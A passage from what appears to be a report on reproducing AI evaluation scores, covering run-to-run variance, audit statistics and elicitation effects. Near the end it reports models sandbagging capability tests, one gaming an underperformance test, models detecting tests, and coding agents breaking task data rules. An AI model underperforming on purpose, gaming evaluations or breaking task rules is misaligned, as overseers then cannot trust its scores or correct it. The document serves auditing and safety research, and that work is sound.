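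The other remedy is to average over several attempts at each problem, which Yuan and colleagues tested at a temperature of 0.7. For the least stable model on AIME, the standard deviation of the average score across six hardware and batch settings was 1.7 points with 16 attempts and 0.4 points with 64. The 32-bit format did no better with 64 attempts, so the remaining variation probably came mostly from random sampling.

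### Repeated runs of agents

Rounding and chance have more opportunities to affect an agent's results because each task takes many steps. Bjarnason and colleagues tested three open models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs for the agent to fix. They ran each model in two harnesses and at two temperatures, one of them zero. Ten runs of each of the 12 configurations produced 60,000 transcripts.

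The gap between the best and worst of ten supposedly identical runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Qwen3-32B, for instance, scored between 19.8 and 25.2 per cent in one harness at temperature zero. If the developer had recorded the highest score and an auditor's run produced the lowest, their results would differ by more than five points, although neither had done anything wrong.

Setting the temperature to zero did not make the scores steadier in any configuration, and it made them less steady in several. Runs still diverged, but later. For DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for coding, the median position of the first difference between two runs moved from the 5th token to the 56th, which is still near the start of a long transcript. The average score also fell, from 31.4 to 20.4 per cent in the simpler harness. An auditor who lowers the temperature to get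 a cleaner comparison could therefore get a score 11 points below one that was honestly reported.

The overall score also doesn't show how much the set of solved tasks changes between attempts. In the other harness, at its usual temperature, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4 per cent of tasks on an average attempt. Over five attempts, it would solve 52.9 per cent at least once, but only 15.5 per cent every time.

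Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, studied a single task in more depth. They gave coding agents a working program that predicts whether a flight will leave late, and asked them to improve its predictions. Each resulting program's score was the probability that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one, measured on a million flights that the agents never saw. The starting program scored 0.7148. They paired each of three agents with two open models and ran each pairing 52 times under fixed settings.

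Scores from repeated runs of a typical pairing of agent and model had a standard deviation of 0.0107. The average scores of the best and worst pairings differed by only 0.0095, so running the same pairing again could change the score more than switching both the agent and the model. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared three-run averages for pairings that used the same model, the weaker pairing scored higher between 28 and 44 per cent of the time.

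Those figures leave out ten of the 312 runs because the agent broke the task's data rules in them, for example by training on data reserved for evaluation. The ten included the seven highest scores in the experiment, and excluding them lowered the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695. Such runs complicate reperformance. If an agent takes a forbidden shortcut in about 3 per cent of runs, a developer's handful of runs may include one when the auditor's does not. Their scores will then differ, and someone will have to read what the agent did to find out why.

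The experiment also separates variation in the agent's work from variation in the scoring. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka rebuilt and rescored some of the finished programs, and the scores changed by only about 0.0002, roughly a fiftieth of the variation between runs. But they studied only one task. They also reached the models through hosted services whose software and routing could change without notice, so some of the variation they measured between supposedly identical runs may come from those changes.

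### Changing environments and scoring models

An agent that browses the web or installs software depends on things outside the evaluator's control. A page may change, a search engine may reorder its results, or a slow connection may cause a command to time out. If an auditor repeats a test of such an agent six months later and gets a lower score, the cause may be a different model or a small change to a website, such as a moved button.

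Evaluators can prevent this by freezing the environment. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 23 business applications that ran on the evaluators' own machines, with fixed software versions and data, and restored the same starting state before every task. Across four models, the best of three attempts still scored about 8 points higher on average than a single attempt. Because the applications were reset each time, the differences between attempts must have come mostly from the agents or from the checks that a language model scored. Freezing the environment still helps because it removes one possible explanation when two scores disagree.

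Scoring models can also give different verdicts on repeated calls, even at temperature zero, according to work by Tamba cited in *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over policy reports. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images and software tools, complete reruns of the model Kimi 2.6 had a standard deviation of 0.70 points. Having a scoring model mark one fixed set of Kimi transcripts three times gave a standard deviation of 0.79. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the figures were 1.21 and 0.95. These figures are rough, since each rests on three repeats and the settings may have differed, but scoring alone seems to have produced about as much variation as a complete rerun.

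*AgentLens* (2026) repeated a coding test five times and found that results varied mainly because the agent sometimes finished a task and sometimes did not. Of the 32 test points, 15 passed in every run, one failed in every run, and 16 passed in some runs and failed in others. The overall score still had a standard deviation of less than one point out of 100.

A scorer with fixed rules makes the source of variation easier to find. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which tests whether models can operate particle physics software, uses such a scorer, so any difference between its repeats must come from the models' answers. The standard deviation across five repeats averaged 0.0126 on a scale from 0 to 1. But fixed rules do not guarantee a steady score. *AlphaEval* (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Code agent with Opus 4.6 three times on several kinds of office work. The largest standard deviation, 4.72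 points, was in an area with rule-based checks, while an area graded by a model had 1.87.

An agent can also get the same score on every run while behaving differently. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), a study of agents that place medical orders, found 22 groups of repeated runs in which the benchmark recorded the same failure although the agent had done materially different things. In a dangerous-capability test, an auditor would want to know whether the model failed harmlessly each time or sometimes came within one step of success.

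### From small open models to commercial ones

Much of the evidence about rounding comes from small models whose weights anyone can download, because researchers need to control the chips and software to isolate the cause. Yuan and colleagues tested models with 7 or 8 billion weights, Fu and colleagues tested models with 8 to 12 billion, and Xin and colleagues tested models with up to 70 billion. Bjarnason and colleagues' largest model had 123 billion weights and ran on its developer's hosted service, where scores varied similarly to those on the researchers' machines.

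The mechanism should carry over to commercial models, which also run in batches on parallel chips. Zhu and Zhang sent byte-identical requests to a shared service on successive days and got different rankings, which is consistent with this. Results also varied between runs in *Business Arena* (2026), which had models run a simulated business ten times each. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made the most money on average but finished one run with less than it started with. The study's reliability figures imply that about 63 per cent of the variance in single-run results came from lasting differences between models, and the rest from differences between runs of the same model.

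An auditor cannot work out from these experiments how many points to allow for a particular commercial model. Long chains of reasoning probably increase the variation, as they did for the two DeepSeek models. A model's score has little room to vary if the model passes nearly all the tasks or almost none. Results from commercial models also combine the effects of rounding, random sampling, the environment and the scorer, which outsiders can rarely separate. A developer can separate them because it controls the machines, and the most useful evidence it could give an auditor is probably the results of its own repeated runs of the evaluation in question.

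### When to expect identical outputs

An auditor can realistically get identical outputs on a question-and-answer test if the developer planned for this when making the original record. The developer must have used kernels whose results actually don't depend on the batch for that model, and stored the seed if the temperature was above zero. The auditor then needs the same checkpoint, software version, type of chip and number of chips. For an agent, every tool must also return the same text at every step, including the date and the order of file listings if the agent can see them. This is feasible in a frozen environment but not on the live web.

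The auditor cannot add these conditions afterwards. A deterministic mode will make the auditor's own runs agree with one another, but it will not reproduce the text of an earlier run made without it. That text depended on the other requests the server was processing at the time, and few developers are likely to have recorded those.

For everything else, including most agent tests and anything run on a shared commercial service, the auditor can expect only a similar distribution of results. The auditor then compares averages over several runs and uses statistics to determine how close they should be.

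Finding a similar distribution of scores across several seeds is in one respect better evidence than reproducing a single run exactly. A seed fixes one of many possible results, so a developer could try 20 seeds, record the lowest score and give the auditor that seed. The auditor's rerun would match the original token for token, but the score would still be too low. An auditor who gets an identical match should run the evaluation again with new seeds.

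## The statistics of comparing a rerun with a recorded score

Suppose a developer has a test of 200 tasks and a policy that requires stronger safeguards for any model that scores 50 per cent or more. The developer ran the test once and recorded 42 per cent (84 tasks solved). An auditor runs the same checkpoint once with the same harness and settings and gets 47 per cent (94 tasks). The auditor has to decide whether the five-point gap points to a problem or is ordinary variation between runs.

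### How much a score varies by chance

Let *pᵢ* be the chance that the model solves task *i* in one attempt. The variance of that attempt's result (the square of its standard deviation) is *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*). This is zero for a task the model always or never solves, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 for a task it solves half the time. If the attempts are independent, their variances add up, so the score of a run on *N* tasks has

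variance = Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) / *N*²

where Σ means the sum over all tasks.

A single run does not show each task's chance of success, *pᵢ*, so evaluators usually estimate the variance of the score with the binomial formula, *P*(1 − *P*)/*N*, where *P* is the average chance of success and *N* is the number of tasks. This treats every task as equally hard. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses the law of total variance to separate variation between answers to the same question from variation between questions. By the same law, the variance of the score on a fixed set of tasks is [*P*(1 − *P*) − *V*]/*N*, where *V* is the variance of *pᵢ* across tasks. Since *V* cannot be negative, the binomial formula gives an upper bound on this variance.

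For a score of 42 per cent on 200 tasks, the binomial standard deviation is 3.5 points. But if the model always solves 40 of the tasks, never solves 72 and has even odds on the other 88, its average is still 42 per cent and the standard deviation is only 2.3 points. If it always solves 70, never solves 102 and has even odds on the other 28, the standard deviation falls to 1.3 points.

Real agents show the same pattern. Bjarnason and colleagues measured standard deviations between 0.7 and 1.8 points in their 12 configurations on 500 tasks, while the binomial formula gives between 1.7 and 2.2 points for the same average scores. The measured figure is lower in every configuration, typically by about 30 per cent, although in the closest case it is 1.8 points against a binomial 1.9.

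Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, however. A measured value of 1.5 points is compatible with a true value from about 1.0 to 2.7. Task-level results give a much more precise estimate. Wang simulated five runs of a 100-question test and estimated the variance both from the five total scores and from the results on each question. The estimates based on total scores had about 500 times the variance of those based on individual questions.

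### What the five-point gap means

When two runs are independent, the variance of the gap between them is the sum of their variances. Each run has a binomial standard error (the standard deviation of an estimate) of about 3.5 points, so the gap has a standard error of 5.0 points. The observed gap is about one standard error. Two honestly conducted runs would differ by at least that much nearly a third of the time, so the rerun is consistent with the recorded score.

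The rerun does not show that the model is below the 50 per cent threshold. A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of a score, so the rerun's interval runs from about 40 to 54 per cent and includes the threshold. The recorded score's interval, from about 35 to 49 per cent, is entirely below it. Averaging the two runs would give 44.5 per cent, with an interval that ends just below 50, but this assumes that the recorded score is sound, which is what the auditor set out to check.

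The right interval also depends on the question. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises statistical guidance from February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The usual interval is valid for the wider population but too wide for the fixed set. An auditor checking a recorded score is asking only about those 200 tasks and can use a narrower interval. An auditor assessing a claim that the model lacks a dangerous ability should use the usual interval, because the claim also covers other tasks.

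### Comparing the runs task by task

If the developer kept the result of every task, the auditor can compare the two runs task by task, which is better than comparing two totals. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) recommend a version of McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks whose outcome differs between two runs. If nothing has changed between the runs, a task with different outcomes is as likely to have gone from failure to success as from success to failure.

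Suppose 44 of the 200 tasks flipped, 27 in the rerun's favour and 17 in the record's. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 17 per cent of the time, so there is little reason for suspicion. Now suppose only 14 tasks flipped, 12 of them in the rerun's favour. The recorded score is still 42 per cent and the rerun score 47 per cent, but a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven only 1.3 per cent of the time. The auditor should look for a cause.

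The variance of the gap is roughly the share of flipped tasks divided by *N*, so its standard error is 3.3 points with 44 flips and 1.9 with 14. Treating the scores as independent gave 5.0 in both cases, and an auditor who makes this mistake will miss real discrepancies. Kübler and colleagues calculate that it overstates the standard error by a factor of about 2.2 when a model scores around 50 per cent and a tenth of the tasks flip.

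Flips can also reveal a problem that the total score doesn't show. If two of the auditor's runs differ from each other on 20 tasks, but each differs from the developer's run on 60, the model or setup has probably changed, even if all three scores are 42 per cent.

These checks depend on records that evaluators often do not keep or release. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of extended reasoning, recorded the outcome of each task under each condition but did not link the outcomes across conditions, which ruled out a paired test. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 claims that a compressed model performed as well as the original. None of the claims came with task-level outputs for the tests behind it.

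### How many runs it takes

To find a gap of *d* points between two averages, each side needs about

*n* = 2(*z*₁ + *z*₂)²*s*²/*d*²

runs, where *s* is the standard deviation between runs. The value of *z*₁ sets the risk of a false alarm and is 1.96 for the usual 5 per cent. The value of *z*₂ sets the power, meaning the chance of detecting a gap that really exists, and is 0.84 for 80 per cent.

With *s* at 1.5 points, the median in Bjarnason and colleagues' experiments, detecting a 2-point gap takes about 9 runs per side and detecting a 1-point gap takes 36. Raising the power to 95 per cent increases the number of runs for the 2-point gap from 9 to 15 per side. Tests that score a single task can need far more runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that separating the coding agents they compared would take 39 to 113 runs per side.

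Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, advises choosing *d* before seeing any results and setting it to the smallest difference that would change the decision. For an auditor, that difference depends on how far the recorded score is from the threshold.

The formula assumes that both sides make the same number of runs, but the auditor cannot add runs to the developer's original record. If the developer made *m* runs and the auditor makes *n*, the smallest gap the comparison can detect with 80 per cent power is 2.8*s*√(1/*m* + 1/*n*). The table gives this gap in percentage points for *s* = 1.5.

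| Runs in the developer's record | 1 rerun | 3 reruns | 10 reruns | Unlimited reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

If the developer recorded only one run, no number of reruns can reliably reveal a gap much below 2.8*s*, or about 4 points here. The auditor may learn the model's average almost exactly but still can't tell whether the recorded score was unlucky or wrong. With more reruns, the auditor can still answer the safety question. If nine reruns of the 200-task test average 45 per cent and *s* is 2.3 points, the 95 per cent interval for those tasks runs from 43.5 to 46.5. The model's average on them is then below the threshold, even if something went wrong in the original run.

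Repeated runs help more when checking a recorded score than when comparing two models. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), taking ten answers per question from each of two models, instead of one, cuts the smallest detectable gap on a 198-question test from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The gap falls no further because the models differ in which questions they tend to get wrong, and repetition does not remove that source of error. That source is absent when one model is rerun on the same questions, and by Miller's formula the same increase in answers then cuts the smallest detectable gap from 11.5 to 3.6 points.

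However, the auditor's setup may differ from the developer's in ways that shift every run, perhaps because of different chips or server software. ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (1994), an international standard for laboratory tests, allows a wider gap between laboratories than within one for this reason. If consistent differences between laboratories have a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard allows two laboratories' averages to differ by up to 2.8 points, even after unlimited runs. When a gap exceeds the limit, the standard treats all the measurements behind it as suspect, including the checker's.

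### Why finding no difference is not confirmation

A weak enough test will almost never detect a difference, so a nonsignificant result does not by itself confirm the recorded score. If auditors treated it as confirmation, they would confirm more scores by rerunning fewer tasks. If the auditor had rerun only 20 of the 200 tasks and treated the scores as independent, the gap would have had to reach about 31 points to count as significant.

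An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The auditor fixes a tolerance beforehand, then assumes the true gap is at least that large until the results show otherwise. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests, one to rule out too large an increase in the score and one to rule out too large a decrease. At the 5 per cent level, this is equivalent to checking whether the 90 per cent interval for the gap lies entirely within the tolerance. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used this method to test whether eight models performed equally well, with a tolerance of 5 points fixed in advance and further checks at 3 and 7.

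In the 200-task example with 44 flips, the 90 per cent interval for the gap runs from −0.5 to 10.5 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, the auditor cannot confirm the recorded score, but cannot reject it either because the interval includes zero. The rerun is therefore inconclusive, and audit reports need to allow for that result.

The auditor could instead report that a gap of more than 10.5 points is unlikely. This is true and sometimes useful, but the 10.5 figure comes from the results. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) treats such limits as statements about which effects the data exclude, not as proof of equivalence. If a tolerance chosen after seeing the results counted as proof, any rerun could pass, because some tolerance is always wide enough. None of the 16 claims that Singh examined came with a numerical tolerance set in advance.

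Confirmation takes slightly more runs than detection. If the true gap is zero, the number of runs per side is 2(1.645 + 1.28)²*s*² divided by the square of the tolerance. With *s* at 1.5 points, a 2-point tolerance requires 10 runs per side and a 1-point tolerance requires 39. Singh's published sample sizes use 0.84 in place of 1.28, which is correct for a single one-sided test. A score has to pass two such tests to be confirmed, so his sample sizes give about 60 per cent power instead of the 80 per cent he intended.

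### Setting the tolerance by distance from the threshold

A tolerance is too wide if a gap within it could change the release decision. The recorded 42 per cent is 8 points below the threshold, so the tolerance has to be smaller than 8. The fraction is a matter of judgement, but half the distance, or 4 points, is reasonable because it leaves some room for errors that a rerun would repeat, such as a weak harness. An auditor who wants to finish the rerun before looking at the recorded score can still write down the rule "half the distance" at the start.

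This tolerance stays the same however noisy the test is, so a noisier test requires more runs. A margin based on the variation in the developer's own runs would instead widen with the noise.

If *s* is 2.3 points, confirming the score within 4 points takes about 6 runs each from the developer and the auditor. If the developer recorded only one run, the auditor could expect to confirm the score only to within about 7 points, even with unlimited reruns.

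The number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the square of the tolerance. If the tolerance is half the distance to the threshold, a recorded score of 49 per cent has a tolerance of half a point, which takes 64 times as many runs as a tolerance of 4 points. Few auditors will make several hundred runs of an agent test, and a developer with a score that close would do better to apply the safeguards. For a recorded score of 10 per cent, the tolerance could be 20 points, and one rerun would usually be enough. It is therefore practical for auditors to check scores far from the threshold, including any that are low only because of a mistake in the original run.

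For a safety claim, the main concern is that the recorded score is too low, so the auditor may decide beforehand to test only for that. In the example, the result still does not support the claim, because the upper limit of 10.5 points exceeds the 8-point distance to the threshold. The auditor therefore cannot rule out a true score above 50 per cent.

### Tasks that succeed or fail together

The binomial variance formula assumes that attempts at different tasks are independent. If ten tasks use the same practice network and it crashes during a run, all ten attempts fail together. The variance of a run's score can then exceed the formula's value, which would otherwise be an upper bound.

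Related tasks cause a separate problem when the evaluator wants to generalize from the test to similar tasks. Miller examined a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that understands a passage tends to answer several of its questions correctly, so the questions provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Accounting for this roughly tripled the standard error. The same adjustment nearly doubled it for a mathematics test that repeats each question in several languages.

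If the 200 tasks came in 20 groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.2 between results in the same group, the variance would be 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times the binomial figure. The rerun's 95 per cent interval would then be about 35 to 59 per cent. Rerunning the same tasks more times would not narrow the interval much, because the evaluator needs more groups.

### Recording the lowest of several runs

All these comparisons depend on the recorded score coming from a typical run, and it does not if the developer ran the evaluation six times and recorded only the lowest score. If scores are normally distributed, the lowest of six is on average 1.27 standard deviations below the mean. With an *s* of 2.3 points, the recorded score for a model with a true average of 45 per cent would typically be about 42 per cent.

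Choosing the best of several runs measurably raises the score. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka kept the best rule-abiding program from three attempts, its score was typically 0.0081 above that of a single attempt, or about three quarters of the standard deviation between runs. This was a legitimate way to choose a program to use, but it would be wrong to present the chosen score as typical. An unusual run can also mislead when nobody has deliberately selected it. Jarmak once saw one coding setup lead another by 0.054, but the lead shrank to 0.0035 when she averaged three runs of each.

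Rerunning one evaluation is a poor way to detect that the recorded score was the lowest of several. Even if unlimited reruns gave the auditor the model's exact average, the lowest of six scores would fall outside the normal 95 per cent range only 14 per cent of the time. The lowest of 20 would do so 40 per cent of the time.

The auditor has a better chance of detecting selected scores when rerunning many evaluations once each. If the recorded scores are from typical runs, about half the reruns should score higher. If each recorded score is the lowest of six, a new run will score higher six times out of seven, because any of the seven runs is equally likely to be the lowest. An auditor who reruns 20 evaluations would then expect about 17 higher scores instead of 10. Typical runs would produce 17 or more in only about one in 800 audits, if the evaluations are independent.

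A lopsided result does not prove that the developer selected its scores, because a software update that fixes a common failure could also raise most of the reruns. The auditor needs the developer's log of every run to distinguish between these explanations.

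## Experiments on elicitation: how testing effort changes the score

Repeating an evaluation gives a better estimate of the model's average score in one setup. A different setup can change that average, sometimes by much more than the five-point gap in the 200-task example. Elicitation means trying to find a setup that brings out the model's best performance.

*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) defines the expected success rate as a function *A*(*M*, *π*; *D*, *I*, *E*, *H*, *B*), where *M* is the model, *π* is the procedure for using it (such as one attempt or several), *D* is the tasks, *I* is the information the model can see, *E* is the environment, *H* is the harness and *B* is the budget. A recorded score estimates *A* for one combination of these seven variables.

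The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tried many ways to bring out more of a model's ability. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists better prompts, different sampling settings, fine-tuning (further training on particular tasks), ways around the model's safeguards, and better harnesses. AISI conceded that it was still far from getting as much out of a model as a well-motivated attacker could.

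### Token budgets

The largest controlled experiment comes from AISI. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five tests, using the same simple harness. They gave each attempt a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens and let the model submit as many answers as it liked. They also recorded how many tokens it had used when it first submitted its best answer, so the same runs provide a score for every smaller budget. The table shows the average gain in score between the budget evaluators typically use and the largest one tested.

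| Test | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

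The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the sample had only 12 problems. HealthBench scores hardly changed even though the token budget grew about 600-fold. AISI suspects that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

Hacking tasks allow that kind of checking. AISI's practice network "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. OpenAI cites AISI's finding that raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent, and that performance was still rising at 100 million. The 59 per cent is probably a relative increase in the steps completed, since AISI plotted steps against tokens. In McFadyen and colleagues' later analysis, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, Anthropic's Claude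 Sonnet 4.5 at a low score and a newer checkpoint of its Mythos Preview at a high one.

According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished that attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI also found that the tokens a task requires grow roughly in proportion to the time it takes a skilled person, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimated that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models could achieve an 80 per cent success rate on hacking tasks that take an expert about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they could achieve the same rate on tasks that take an expert an estimated 14 hours.

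AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that a run with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Evaluations become expensive when they run many tasks several times each. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of points. In its illustration, a model with 5 per cent success at 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent at 50 million, or about 5.4 points per doubling.

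A low token limit can still be sensible. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* keeps the 2.5-million-token limit to compare models over time. Under that limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks. Without it, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt. An auditor who kept the limit would reproduce AISI's result but still underestimate the model's capability.

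Using more tokens sometimes barely improves the score. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents that train other models. On a difficult mathematics competition, about 14 million extra tokens led to only one more solved problem, which could have been chance. The agent used the extra tokens to refine its original strategy and didn't find a better one.

### Attempts and feedback

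Extra attempts can change the score as much as extra tokens can. According to OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5, the model succeeded 66.7 per cent of the time on a single attempt at AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, but solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks at least once in five attempts. Irregular, a security company, gave GPT-5.5 eleven harder scenarios. Its average success rate was 26 per cent, but it solved seven of the scenarios (64 per cent) at least once.

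McFadyen and colleagues separated the effect of more attempts from that of more tokens by dividing a fixed token budget among ten independent attempts. On Humanity's Last Exam, the share of questions solved rose from 42 to 61 per cent. On FrontierMath it rose only from 62.5 to 65.3 per cent, and three of the newest models did worse because each attempt had too few tokens.

Being able to resubmit answers raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam by 25.2 points when models were told whether each answer was correct, and by 9.3 points when they were not. Whether it is fair to give this feedback depends on how the model would be used. A hacker can see whether an attack worked, but someone asking for expert advice usually has nobody to check the answers.

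### Harnesses, tools and prompts

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. In December 2025, its maintainers reported in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42 per cent in their own harness and 78 per cent in Claude Code, the company's coding harness. Changing the harness alone produced this 36-point rise. Corrections to the marking later raised the Claude Code score to 95 per cent.

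Higher spending does not explain the improvement. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard lists the Claude Code run at $87 and the runs that scored 42 per cent at $153 or more.

The older Opus 4.1 scored 51 per cent in the maintainers' harness and 42 per cent in Claude Code. The difference is four tasks out of 45 in single runs, so it may be due to chance. An evaluator who used only the maintainers' harness would have concluded that the newer model was weaker than its predecessor. The maintainers do not know why the harness mattered so much. They guess that Anthropic tuned the newer models to work with Claude Code, or that detailed instructions that helped weaker models now get in the way.

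Claude Code does not improve Opus 4.5's score on every evaluation. METR (2026) compared it with ReAct, a harness that provides little more than the basic agent loop, by measuring the length of software task the model could complete with each. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7 per cent of the samples. For GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex harness came out ahead of METR's own harness in only 14.5 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant. Raising Claude Code's token budget from 8 to 32 million barely changed the result.

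A developer's choice of a plain harness is not in itself evidence of weak testing. To judge that, an auditor needs to try a second harness on the same tasks.

Some parts of a harness matter mainly on long tasks. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and a long attempt can exceed that limit. Compaction replaces earlier parts of the attempt with a summary so that the model can continue. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 performed better on the company's practice networks with compaction, and that testing without it would understate what certain models can do.

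The tools and information a model is given also affect how hard a task is. In one test of attacks on web applications, OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 neither the source code nor a description of the weakness. This is a suitable way to measure whether the model can find an unknown weakness, but a low score would be weak evidence about whether it could exploit a published one.

The effect of prompts is harder to isolate because each harness has its own prompts. METR noticed that GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended its work by offering further help, although no user was there to reply. Codex's designers had written its prompts for conversations with people, and METR suspects that the lack of a reply put the model at a disadvantage.

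### Fine-tuning and refusals

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it can bring out abilities that prompting does not. It can also make a model worse under other conditions. *Budget Internalization* (2026) examined six models trained to solve problems within a fixed token budget. Near that budget, they scored 11.7 to 46.7 points higher than the same models without the training, but at the largest budgets tested they scored 17.2 to 35.0 points lower.

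A developer might test a fine-tuned model at a budget near its training limit and reasonably believe it had found the strongest version, even though an attacker with a larger budget would do better with the version before fine-tuning. *Budget Internalization* recommends reporting scores at several budgets, which would expose this problem if the developer did so for both versions.

When SecureBio, a non-profit, tested GPT-5.5 on biology tasks, frequent refusals limited what it could conclude from one of the tests. AISI and its US counterpart received a version with fewer refusals, as well as one representative of the version OpenAI planned to release. An auditor who wants to know what the model could do without its safeguards should test the version with fewer refusals. However, that version is a different checkpoint, so the auditor cannot use its score to confirm one recorded on the release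 version.

### Deliberate underperformance and test awareness

Refusals are visible in a transcript, but deliberately bad answers are harder to detect. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes underperformed in tests to avoid losing capabilities that would help it achieve a long-term goal.

Apollo, which tests models for deception, later tried to provoke the same behaviour in GPT-5.5. It told the model that a high score might lead the developer to remove the ability or block the model's release, then compared its answers with those it gave when the test had no such incentive. Despite the incentive to score below 50 per cent, GPT-5.5 answered 99.6 per cent of the questions correctly, and it scored 100 per cent on two related tests. It was the first OpenAI model Apollo had evaluated that did not underperform on any of its tests of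 this kind.

However, Apollo also found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected its behaviour was being tested in 52 per cent of the samples with the incentive, and in none of those without it. In some samples the model named the kind of test. It may have answered correctly because it had no inclination to underperform, or because it realised that Apollo was checking for underperformance. If the second explanation is right, the result is weak evidence about how the model behaves in an ordinary capability evaluation, where nothing suggests that anyone is checking. The model could also answer almost all of these questions correctly. On a hard hacking task that it fails half the time anyway, a few deliberate failures would be much harder to notice.

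A model that suspects it is being tested may also misjudge what the evaluator wants. Forkast, a news site, reports that OpenAI's later model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to game one of Apollo's tests for underperformance, and that in about 70 per cent of the samples where it did so, it was completely wrong about the test's purpose.

Researchers can study the problem more directly by training a model to hide an ability they know it has. For example, they can train it to answer badly unless the prompt contains a password, then test which elicitation methods recover the ability without the password. Repeating the same questions will not recover it. Fine-tuning on correct answers is more likely to work because it changes the weights that produce the bad answers. But underperformance that researchers trained into a model may be easier to remove than underperformance that arose during ordinary training.

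A rerun can repeat an underestimate of the model's capability. The auditor tests the same weights, so if something in the prompt or the environment led the model to underperform for the developer, it will probably do so again. The two scores will then match, and more reruns will only make the auditor more confident in a score that is too low.

The auditor might detect this, but only if it changes something. It can remove cues that suggest a test, run the test with and without a reason to score badly, as Apollo did, or fine-tune the model. It can also read the model's reasoning, although that helps only if the model writes down its suspicions. According to OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra, a more recent model, Astra has lower "monitorability" (roughly, how easily others can detect misbehaviour) than GPT-5.6 Sol.

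### Checking the record or testing the claim

An auditor can check the recorded score by copying the developer's harness and budget, but will repeat any weakness in them. A stronger setup would let the auditor test the safety claim, though not whether the recorded score was accurate.

In the 200-task example, the developer recorded 42 per cent against a threshold of 50. Suppose its budget was 2 million tokens per task, and an auditor using a better harness and 50 million tokens per task gets 58 per cent. The auditor's result casts doubt on the claim that the model is below the threshold, but the 16-point gap could come from the extra effort, from a mistake in the original run, or from both. If the auditor also averages 43 per cent over several runs in the developer's setup, the record is probably accurate and the extra effort explains most of the gap. A third set of runs, with the developer's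 harness and the larger budget, would show how much of the gap came from the budget.

If the auditor can do only a few runs, most should use the stronger setup, since confirming the result of a weak test does little for safety. A small sample in the developer's setup is still useful for catching faults in the auditor's setup. METR similarly used its existing results as a check when it tried Claude Code and Codex. It read transcripts of tasks on which these new harnesses did much worse than the old ones, and found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks.

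OpenAI's May 2026 guidance to outside evaluators matches the harness to the claim:

- **What a system can do:** use the strongest credible setup, with the tools and budget "a capable user would reasonably use".
- **How systems compare:** keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same, and use either one shared harness or a fixed set chosen in advance.
- **Whether safeguards hold:** use the strongest credible attack for the type of attacker in question.

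None of the three covers checking a developer's recorded score. To check that score, the auditor has to keep the developer's harness even if it is poor, which would be a mistake under the first heading. The second is closest, but it controls the setup to compare different systems, while reperformance tests the same system twice.

OpenAI also asks evaluators measuring its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex. METR (2026) received a Codex setup guide for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. If the developer and the auditor use the same public harness, one run can serve both purposes reasonably well. The auditor should still try at least one setup that the developer did not recommend, because the developer and the auditor may have overlooked the same weakness.

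### Why a higher outside score counts for more

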